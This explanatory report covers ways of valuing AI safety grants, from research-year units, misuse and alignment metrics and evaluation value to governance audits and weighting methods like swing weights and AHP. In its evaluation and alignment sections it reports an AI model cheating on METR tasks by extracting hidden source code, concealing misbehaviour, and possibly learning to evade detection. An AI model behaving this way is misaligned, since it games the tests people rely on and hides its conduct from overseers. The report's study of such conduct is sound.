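Nobody can observe a fall of one basis point, so some analysts count something earlier in the causal chain. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a model of programmes that bring people into AI safety research. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist is working now, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with hostile inputs). The model scales other people's work up or down from there and discounts future work for the chance that the person leaves the field. A programme's benefit is the expected number of these years with it minus the expected number without it.

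| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for young students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a research conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

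The social event appears to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the fellowship. The Center for AI Safety warned against taking such results out of context, because the fellowship had aims besides technical research and a programme's results can change with its budget. It said in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) that the models should support its decisions but not determine them.

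The ranking also depends on when research is most useful. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, because early researchers can shape a small field. At that rate, one research year now is worth about six research years in eight years' time, when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. For someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because it can study more advanced models, one research year now is worth only 0.23 of a research year then. If later research is worth more, the student programmes do better relative to the professional ones, and the stipends can rank first.

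A simpler unit is the cost of one new researcher. An analyst divides a training programme's budget by the number of participants who become safety researchers and would not have done so otherwise. Suppose that a camp spends $150,000 on 100 people and that 5 of them enter the field because of it, at a cost of $30,000 each. If each does ten good years of research, that is about 333 research years per $1 million, close to the figure for undergraduate stipends. But this leaves out the researchers' salaries. At $100,000 a year, which is within the range that NunoSempere uses, the full cost of each researcher is $1.03 million, and $1 million yields only about 10 research years. A funder that also expects to pay the salaries should use the lower figure.

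More recent attempts cover other outputs. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Chen and Abramovitch compared video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They multiplied viewing time by factors for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits AI safety. They started with videos partly because the data were easy to get. A reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, accepts the three factors but argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is to make people act.

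None of these units measures how much a programme's output lowers risk. A research year reduces harm only if it produces a useful result, developers adopt it, and it works on the systems that turn out to be dangerous. If a research year has the same average effect in every programme, the funder can rank research programmes without knowing the size of that effect. The funder does need to know it to compare a programme that produces research with one that produces laws. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that its unit gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so it would miss most of programme D's effect. The Center suggested setting a fixed exchange rate between research years and other goods, or estimating the effect of both on risk. It had avoided estimating risk directly because this would need strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes.

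NunoSempere tried to estimate this last step for technical research. He combined guesses about how much existential risk the whole AI safety community has removed (0.01% to 2%), how many people it includes (300 to 10,000), how long they have worked and what they cost. The result was between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed, nearly a 700-fold range. He still recommends intermediate units because they are practical to estimate, but says that comparing one unit with another again requires relative values or a direct estimate of risk.

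### Goals that may have no common unit

All of these conversions assume that there is a correct exchange rate, or at least a reasonable one. Some philosophers doubt this. Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable values, which no common unit can measure, from incomparable ones, which cannot be ranked. Values can be incommensurable and still comparable. For example, a funder may be sure that halving the risk of losing control of AI is better than slightly reducing concentration of power, without having a unit that measures both.

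Goals are hard to convert into one unit when neither option is clearly better. Suppose a funder cannot say whether a 1% cut in loss-of-control risk is better or worse than a 1% cut in concentration-of-power risk. If the two were exactly equal, raising the first cut to 1.1% would make it better. If the funder still cannot say which is better, the two were not equal. Chang holds that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If she is right, the funder's values do not determine a precise exchange rate between the two risks.

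The usual reply is that a funder has to choose anyway. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) says such questions "cannot be avoided" because charitable resources are limited, and GiveWell argues that every choice between programmes at least implicitly ranks their outcomes. In the invented example, for $1 million, B removes 0.4 percentage points more of the loss-of-control risk than D does, while D removes 0.8 points more of the concentration-of-power risk and also does more about misuse. A funder that picks B because it thinks B does more good must value a 1% cut in loss-of-control risk more than twice as much as a 1% cut in concentration-of-power risk.

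This reply is correct about the need to choose, but one choice sets only a limit on the rate. The funder in this example might think the first cut is worth three times the second, or thirty times. It might also have picked B for another reason, such as its staff's expertise, or because it had to pick something. Survey answers have the same problem. In GiveWell's 2019 survey, which IDinsight ran, many people refused to give up saving a life for any number of cash transfers, according to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. They may have thought that no sum could compensate for a death. But IDinsight also worried that people's answers to hypothetical questions differ from what they would actually do, and workers do accept slightly more dangerous jobs for higher pay.

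A funder can often rank programmes without settling whether all the goals can be converted into one unit, because a range of conversion rates may be enough. With the original probabilities, C removes the most risk per dollar if loss of control is between about 0.23 and 2.2 times as bad as each of the other two outcomes. A funder who can't name an exact rate, or doubts that one exists, can still put C first if every rate they find reasonable falls within that range.

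## What can be measured in misuse, alignment, evaluation and governance work?

Funders cannot directly observe what share of a risk a programme removes. They have to estimate it from things they can observe, such as test results or new laws, and can easily start treating these as goals too.

### Ends, means and double counting

Reducing harm from each of the three risks is an end, because the funder values it for its own sake. A better test of AI models or a law that requires audits is only a means. The funder can tell the two apart by asking whether it would still pay for something that did nothing for the other goals on the list, and few people would pay for a test that changed nothing.

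Suppose the funder values the three percentages equally and adds them up. It then adds a fourth objective, "a new AI safety law", and gives programme D five points for it.

| Programme (invented) | Sum of three percentages | Per $1M | Sum with points for the law | Per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | 9 | 2.25 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B: Alignment research | 7 | 1.17 | 7 | 1.17 |
| C: Evaluation | 7 | 2.33 | 7 | 2.33 |
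| D: Governance | 10 | 2.0 | 15 | 3.0 |

D rises from third to first, although it prevents no more harm than before. Its 3%, 3% and 4% already include whatever the law achieves, so the extra points count the same benefit twice.

The law is still useful as evidence, because the funder can use D's chance of getting it passed to estimate how much risk D removes. If that seems impossible to estimate, the funder can score governance programmes on the laws alone, but it can't add that score to the score for risk removed. A funder that also values the law for another reason, perhaps because it wants elected bodies to decide how companies use AI, can add an objective for that reason and score only that part of the law's value.

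Two grantees can also claim the same benefit. If C's test reveals that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and A's safeguard then stops the model from doing so, both grantees may report that they prevented the harm. If neither the test nor the safeguard would have prevented the harm alone, the funder should estimate their combined effect.

Each kind of work has its own route from a grant to less harm, and a funder can usually measure only part of it.

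| Kind of work | Route from grant to less harm | Usable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developers adopt a safeguard, so people who want to cause harm get less help and fewer succeed | Success rates at a dangerous task with and without AI |
| Alignment | Researchers find a better training method, developers use it on their strongest models, and those models behave as intended | Share of known failures removed on tests |
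| Evaluation | A test reveals what a system can do, and a developer or regulator makes a better decision | Decisions changed, and what was at stake in each |
| Governance | A legislature enacts a rule, developers comply, and they act more safely as a result | Enactment, compliance and effect, each recorded separately |

### Misuse work

A safeguard can at most remove the help that AI gives to people who want to cause harm, so a funder of misuse work needs to know how large that help is. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic,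 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

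A funder can use this ratio to calculate the most that safeguards could achieve. If AI multiplies the success rate by *r*, then a share 1 − 1/*r* of its users' successes would not have happened without it. This share is 30% for *r* = 1.42 and 62% at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, AI makes people less successful, so a safeguard would prevent nothing. If every attempt resembled the trial, a perfect safeguard would prevent about 30% of successful attempts, and programme A would have to be a little over a quarter as effective to achieve its invented 8%.

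The harm also depends on how many people succeed without AI, and this baseline proved hard to predict. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. If AI multiplies success by 1.4, then 1,000 attempts produce about 75 extra successes at a baseline of 18.8%, but only 26 at the observed baseline of 6.6%. A funder who used the 18.8% baseline would therefore have valued the same safeguard nearly three times as highly as one who used 6.6%. However, novices found it easier than expected to keep cells alive.

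The low baseline also makes the main result weak evidence that AI doesn't help. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

It also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Later models and better tools built around them may help more. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. The trial also couldn't measure how many people want to try, which matters as much as each person's chance of success. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may also refuse medical researchers, and a success rate among attackers leaves out that harm.

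### Alignment research

In alignment research, a funder can count how often a model fails tests of known kinds of misbehaviour before and after someone tries to fix it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this for ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five AI agents at a time worked on fixing one failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, looked at the score and tried again.

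Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, a model that goes from 40% honest answers to 70% has closed half of its gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. A method that made no difference on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

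The agents reduced all ten failures, closing 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 82% for deception. The improvement carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Inferring the risk of a catastrophe from this is much harder. Chen and colleagues call the tests only proxies for how models behave in use, and say that no test exists for unknown or very rare failures. If a model gives no bad answers in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, since the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

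A better score can be a bad sign. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and did so fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse behaviour. It said it could become more concerned if it saw much less misbehaviour in later models, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

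So programme B's 6% must rest on more than a test score. For example, we could assume that tests can find a third of the loss-of-control risk, that B's methods remove 60% of that third, and that developers have a 30% chance of using them. (These numbers are invented too.) Chen and colleagues' experiments provide evidence about the second number, but very little about the other two.

These results provide better evidence about costs. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, against $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the computing power used to train the models, while one researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an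 advantage in this comparison because they could revise their methods after each score and the humans couldn't.

Somebody still has to build the tests and check that they measure the right thing, so research as a whole does not become 37 times cheaper. If a $100,000 project spends $60,000 on finding methods and $40,000 on tests, and agents do the first part 37 times more cheaply, the project costs about $41,600. Grants for designing tests may then be a better use of money than grants for finding methods.

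Researchers may also respond to cheap agents by using far more of them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in one month. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46%. Project costs from even a year ago are therefore a poor guide to what a new grant will buy.

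The same agents speed up work on more capable models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, mostly because of AI. Safety research can add to this speed-up. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which may help its developer pay for a stronger one sooner.

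The percentages in the invented table already have such harms subtracted. If B's 6% had left out a side effect that adds 2% to the loss-of-control risk, the correct figure would be 4%, or 0.67 per $1 million. B would then only tie with C on the risk it is meant to reduce. A funder who has subtracted the 2% shouldn't also take points off B for "faster AI progress", because that would count the harm twice.

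### Evaluation work

The value of testing an AI system comes from the decisions the test changes, since the test itself doesn't make the system safer. Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate this value, called the value of information.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of 100, releasing a safe one causes no loss, and delaying any system causes a loss of 5. Without a test, releasing the system has an expected loss of 10% × 100 = 10, so delaying is better. A test is worth nothing if nobody acts on the result. If the developer uses a perfect test and delays only if the system is dangerous, the expected loss is 10% × 5 = 0.5. The test is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, before subtracting the cost of running it.

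| Chance that the system is dangerous | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (release) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 5 (release or delay) | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 5 (delay) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5 (delay) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5 (delay) | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The test is most valuable when the choice between release and delay is close. If the developer is already nearly sure which to choose, the result will seldom change the decision.

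At 10%, the test prevents no harm, because a developer who weighed the costs would have delayed anyway. Its value of 4.5 comes entirely from not delaying safe systems. If the developer would otherwise have released the system, the test prevents all of the expected harm and lowers the expected cost from 10 to 0.5, so it is worth 9.5. A funder who wants to reduce harm should therefore ask what the developer would do without the test.

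Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that a test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Missed dangers add 2% × 100 = 2 to the expected loss, and delays add (8% + 9%) × 5 = 0.85, for a total of 2.85. Delaying every system without testing has an expected loss of 5, so this test is worth 5 − 2.85 = 2.15, less than half as much as a perfect one. If it caught only 50% of dangerous systems, the expected loss would be 5.7, and relying on it would be worse than delaying every system.

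For programme C, the funder could count the decisions that changed because of its results and estimate what was at stake in each. This would miss developers who take more care because they expect a test. It may also give C credit for decisions that developers would have made anyway.

Tests also go out of date. METR gives models software tasks and compares their success with how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By February METR (2026) was describing the collection as "nearly saturated", meaning that few of its tasks could still challenge the best models. In May METR added a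 notice to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if these runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

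Harder tasks extend the life of a test, but not by much. METR estimated in January that the time horizon doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for those since 2024. If METR raised its limit from 16 hours to 128, models would need three doublings to reach the new limit, or about 9 to 13 months at those rates. A funder that pays for a test should expect to pay for its replacement soon afterwards.

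*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Tasks like this are still difficult for models, but people have to score the answers, which takes longer than an automatic check.

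### Governance work

A new law is easy to observe, but it reduces harm only if developers comply with it and compliance makes them act more safely. Illinois has so far only enacted its law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the rules on whistleblowers and on disclosure to the state take effect in January 2027, and the audits start in January 2028.

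The effect of a campaign for SB 315 is only the difference it made to the law's chance of passing, though its funder could already count it as a success. The law's own effect is only what it adds to existing rules. California and New York already had similar laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as substantially harmonised with the one in Illinois. The main addition is the audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states.

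A funder could measure compliance by recording how many of the developers covered by the law complete an audit and how many fix the problems it finds. Neither number can be known before 2028. The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is a far smaller share. Developers' compliance may depend more on their reputation than on the fines.

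Complying with the law might also change very little. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audits "safety audits", but Skadden and Latham & Watkins describe them as compliance audits. A developer with weak safety rules could pass such an audit by following those rules. If customers or legislators then took the result as proof that its models were safe, the law could do harm.

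An auditor may also learn more than it can tell the public. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. This assessment was voluntary, not an audit under SB 315, but a count of completed audits would not show how much the public had learned either.

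The effect of a governance grant is the product of these steps. Suppose programme D funds a campaign that raises an audit law's chance of passing by 40 percentage points, and 80% of developers would comply. If the law's effect is proportional to compliance, full compliance would have to remove 12.5% of the risk from concentration of power for D to achieve its invented 4% reduction (40% × 80% × 12.5% = 4%). A funder who doubts that audits can do this much should lower the 4%. There are no data yet on what such audits achieve, so the 12.5% would have to come from expert ratings.

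## How does a multi-criteria model turn scores and weights into a ranking?

Once a funder has estimated how much of each risk a programme removes, it still has to combine the estimates. The usual method is the additive value model. It gives a programme a score on every objective, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

*V* is the programme's total, *v*₁ is its score on the first objective, from 0 to 100, and *w*₁ is that objective's weight. The weights add up to 1. Morton (2017) warns in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that this elementary arithmetic takes some sophistication to use well, because it is hard to say exactly what the scores and weights mean.

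### Scoring the effects

A value function turns a measure into a score. For the four invented programmes, 0 means no effect and 100 means the best effect among them. Programme A removes 8% of misuse risk, more than any other, so it scores 100 on misuse. C and D each remove 3%, so they each score 3 ÷ 8 × 100 = 37.5.

| Programme (invented) | Misuse score | Loss-of-control score | Concentration-of-power score |
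|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| B: Alignment research | 12.5 | 100 | 0 |
| C: Evaluation | 37.5 | 33.3 | 50 |
| D: Governance | 37.5 | 50 | 100 |

These scores rise in a straight line, which is reasonable for a share of a risk because removing twice the share prevents twice the expected harm. Other measures need a curve. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis-response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. An analyst can find the shape of the curve by asking for midpoints. In Morton's example, a buyer is looking at houses that cost between £120,000 and £220,000. If a fall from £220,000 to £180,000 would please the buyer as much as a fall from £180,000 to £120,000, then £180,000 scores 50.

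Many analysts give a score of 0 to the worst available option instead of to no effect. B's 1% cut in misuse risk would then score 0. If the weights were adjusted to match, the ranking would stay the same, but the ratios between totals would change, which matters if the funder later divides the totals by cost.

### Weighting the swings

These weights are called swing weights, because a move from the bottom to the top of a scale is called a swing. To find them, the funder imagines a programme that does nothing about any of the three risks. It then asks whether it would most want to remove 6% of loss-of-control risk, 8% of misuse risk or 4% of concentration-of-power risk. Morton illustrates the same question with house buyers, who imagine a fairy godmother granting their wishes one at a time and say which order they would choose.

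Suppose the funder chooses loss of control and rates that swing at 100. It considers the misuse swing 60% as valuable and the concentration-of-power swing 40% as valuable, so it rates them at 60 and 40. Dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Programme (invented) | Points from misuse | Points from loss of control | Points from concentration of power | Total |
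|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: Governance | 11.25 | 25 | 20 | 56.25 |
| B: Alignment research | 3.75 | 50 | 0 | 53.75 |
| C: Evaluation | 11.25 | 16.7 | 10 | 37.9 |
| A: Misuse safeguards | 30 | 0 | 5 | 35 |

D comes first because it addresses all three risks. Its lead over B is only 2.5 points, and the totals do not include cost.

The weights also imply how much reducing one risk counts relative to reducing the other. Removing 6% of loss-of-control risk is worth 50 points (8.33 per 1%), and removing 8% of misuse risk is worth 30 points (3.75 per 1%). Removing 1% of loss-of-control risk therefore counts 2.2 times as much as removing 1% of misuse risk.

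For concentration of power, the rate is 5 points for each 1%. This is higher than the rate for misuse, which has the larger weight only because its swing is twice as long. If every scale ran from no effect to complete removal of the risk, the same preferences would give weights of about 0.49 for loss of control, 0.29 for concentration of power and 0.22 for misuse. A weight of 0.3 for misuse is therefore meaningless without the range it refers to.

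The funder can check its ratings against its beliefs about the risks. With the probabilities invented earlier (2% for misuse, 5% for loss of control and 3% for concentration of power), the three swings would remove 16, 30 and 12 basis points. If the outcomes were equally bad, that would give ratings of 53, 100 and 40, close to the funder's own. Its rating of 60 for misuse implies that it thinks a misuse catastrophe is slightly more likely than 2%, or about an eighth worse than the others. If the funder had measured effects in basis points, the scores would already include the probabilities, and the weights should reflect only how bad each outcome would be.

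The funder can also check a rating by shrinking the more valuable swing until it is worth the same as the less valuable one, which Morton calls trade-off weighting. A rating of 60 means that removing 8% of misuse risk is worth as much as removing 3.6% of loss-of-control risk. If the funder would accept removing only 2% of loss-of-control risk instead, the rating should be 33, and B would overtake D.

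### When it is valid to add the scores

Adding scores is valid only if the objectives are preferentially independent, a condition Keeney and Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The trade-off between any two objectives must stay the same whatever the level of a third. According to the Government Analysis Function, the warning sign that this condition doesn't hold is that someone won't state a preference because "it depends" on something else.

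Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. Adding points for each would overvalue a house near both. The buyer really wants somewhere to exercise, so a single objective for exercise facilities solves the problem.

An AI safety funder would have the same problem if it scored evaluation programmes separately on the accuracy of their tests and on how committed developers are to acting on the results. A test that developers ignore is worth nothing, so the amount of misuse reduction the funder would give up for accuracy depends on the developers' commitment. The funder should replace both criteria with the harm prevented by the decisions that the test changes.

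The three risks in the example might not be entirely independent either. Someone might think keeping AI under human control matters less if the humans in control are a small group that nobody can check. But none of the programmes removes more than 4% of the risk from concentration of power, so the trade-off between the other two risks would barely change. Interactions like this can matter much more when options differ greatly.

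With only two objectives, the test is different because there is no third to vary. Suppose a funder thinks that raising loss-of-control reduction from 0% to 2% would exactly offset a fall in misuse reduction from 8% to 4%, and that raising it from 3% to 6% would too. Those two improvements must then be worth the same, so if the first would also offset a fall in misuse reduction from 4% to 1%, the second should as well. Mathematicians call this the Reidemeister condition. Morton shows that preferences that fit an additive model must satisfy it and that, given some technical assumptions, satisfying it guarantees that such a model exists.

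### Stretching a scale without changing its weight

The most common error is to set weights by asking how important each objective is without mentioning the range of outcomes. Morton considers such questions meaningless, although people readily answer them. Nobody can say whether saving money matters more than saving lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. The Government Analysis Function warns that safety may get a very high weight because it sounds important, even when the safest option is only slightly safer than the least safe one.

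The invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the funder receives a fifth proposal, E, which would remove 16% of misuse risk and none of the other risks. The top of the misuse scale rises from 8% to 16%, so the misuse scores of the other four programmes halve. If the funder keeps the same weights because misuse is no more important than before, it gets the totals in the middle column.

| Programme (invented) | Original total | Scale stretched, weights unchanged | Scale stretched, misuse weight corrected |
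|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | 35 | 20 | 26.9 |
| B: Alignment research | 53.75 | 51.9 | 41.3 |
| C: Evaluation | 37.9 | 32.3 | 29.2 |
| D: Governance | 56.25 | 50.6 | 43.3 |
| E: New misuse programme | – | 30 | 46.2 |

B has overtaken D, though neither programme has changed. The funder kept the weight at 0.3 but doubled the length of the scale, which halved the value of each 1% cut in misuse risk. It now values a 1% cut in loss-of-control risk 4.4 times as much as a 1% cut in misuse risk, instead of 2.2 times.

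The misuse swing is now twice as long, so its rating should rise from 60 to 120. The ratings then total 260, which gives weights of 0.46 for misuse, 0.38 for loss of control and 0.15 for concentration of power. D is ahead of B again. The error had swapped those two and, more seriously, put E fourth when it should have been first.

A funder that only partly corrects the misuse rating, and checks only whether the old ranking survives, could easily miss E, the best programme on the list. Any rating above 80 puts D back ahead of B, so a third of the full correction is enough to restore the original order. E comes first only if the rating is above about 111, which takes 85% of the correction.

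### Do people adjust weights to the range?

In experiments, people usually adjust their weights too little when the range of a criterion changes, and how they are asked makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. When they weighted swings or made trade-offs, their weights changed, but less than the model requires.

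*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation was that people pay more attention to the range when they have to compare changes on different objectives. However, trade-offs had another bias, giving more weight to the most important objective than the other two methods did.

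Other studies also found that people adjust too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), who devised the index, reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that the adjustment was too small with both methods they tested. Monat gives their average index as 0.34, with a range from 0.17 to 0.75. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* compared four methods and found that swing and trade-off weights responded significantly more than direct ratings or the analytic hierarchy process, in which people also judge importance.

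In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) found that people barely adjusted their importance weights when the range of options changed. They suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and ignore arbitrary changes to the list. Beattie and Baron's 1991 results fit this explanation. According to Monat, they found no adjustment in five of six experiments, and the exception used made-up scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

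Monat therefore proposes setting the ends of each scale at what people already consider very bad and very good, then asking in the usual way how important each criterion is. In his example, three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. If the scale covers only those three prices, the cheapest car wins, although it saves at most $200 and is no better than the other two on anything else. It still wins narrowly if the buyer cuts the weight to 0.51. Fully correcting the weight, to 0.18, puts the most expensive car first.

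Monat tested swing weights and his own method on 42 people choosing between similar cars. Swing weights ranked the cheapest car above a nearly identical but slightly better one for six participants. His method did so for none, and two-thirds of the participants preferred his method. But he chose cases in which a short price scale was likely to cause problems. His method also leaves part of the range problem unsolved. The price that participants called very poor varied from $22,000 to $60,000, and nobody asked them to consider this when weighting price. If two people give price the same weight, but one person's scale covers $10,000 and the other's covers $40,000, a saving of $1,000 counts four times as much for the first.

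A better solution is to combine fixed scales with swing questions. The ends of the scale determine the scores, and the swing question determines how much the distance between those ends is worth. Because the two steps do different things, they don't correct for the range twice, contrary to Monat's objection. The funder could decide before any proposals arrive that its misuse scale runs from 0% to 20%, and rate that swing at 150, in proportion to its original rating of 60 for 8%. Programme E would then score 80, and no other score or weight would need to change.

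### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, replaces scores with comparisons. People compare the options two at a time on each objective and say how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. An analyst puts the answers for each objective in a matrix and calculates its principal eigenvector, which gives each option a share of the total for that objective. If the answers are perfectly consistent, the shares match the stated ratios. People compare the objectives in the same way to produce the weights. The analyst then multiplies each option's shares by the weights of the objectives and adds up the results.

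AHP is popular because the questions are simple and the answers don't have to be consistent. Suppose someone says that A is twice as good as B, B is three times as good as C, and A is five times as good as C. The first two answers imply that A is six times as good as C, so AHP uses an eigenvector to calculate scores that are a compromise between the answers. The Government Analysis Function cautions that tolerating inconsistency can have unpredictable consequences, and that standard AHP doesn't support value functions or swing weights.

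The main criticism is that adding an option can reverse the order of two others, which is called rank reversal. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, constructs a small example with two equally weighted criteria. Option A is a third as good as B on the first criterion and three times as good on the second. A and B therefore get shares of 1/4 and 3/4 on the first criterion and 3/4 and 1/4 on the second, so they tie at 0.5. He then adds an option C that is worse than B on the first criterion and equal to it on the second. The shares of A, B and C become 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6 on the first criterion and 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 on the second. A now scores 23/60 and B 21/60, although nothing about A or B has changed.

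The reversal happens because the shares on each criterion must add up to 1, and C takes a larger share of the first criterion, where B is strong, than of the second, where A is strong. The same thing happens with the invented programmes. If each is scored by its share of the total reduction in each risk, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, D scores 0.311 and B 0.293. Adding programme E increases the total reduction in misuse risk from 15 to 31 points, and B then leads D by 0.282 to 0.280. Using this method therefore produces the range error automatically. The example ignores a separate problem, which is that a scale from 1 to 9 has no value for a programme with no effect.

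Belton and Gear (1983) first demonstrated rank reversal in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the best score on each criterion instead of by the sum, according to Aires and Ferreira (2018) in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*. Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, replied that this could also reverse ranks. Belton and Gear answered that it would not if analysts changed the weights to match. The example of programme E supports both claims. Dividing by the best score puts B ahead of D if the weights stay the same, but correcting the misuse weight restores the order.

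Saaty also argued that some reversals are reasonable. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) borrows an example from Corbin and Marley about a woman choosing between two hats. She slightly prefers the first, but when the shop assistant finds a duplicate of the first, she buys the second instead because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

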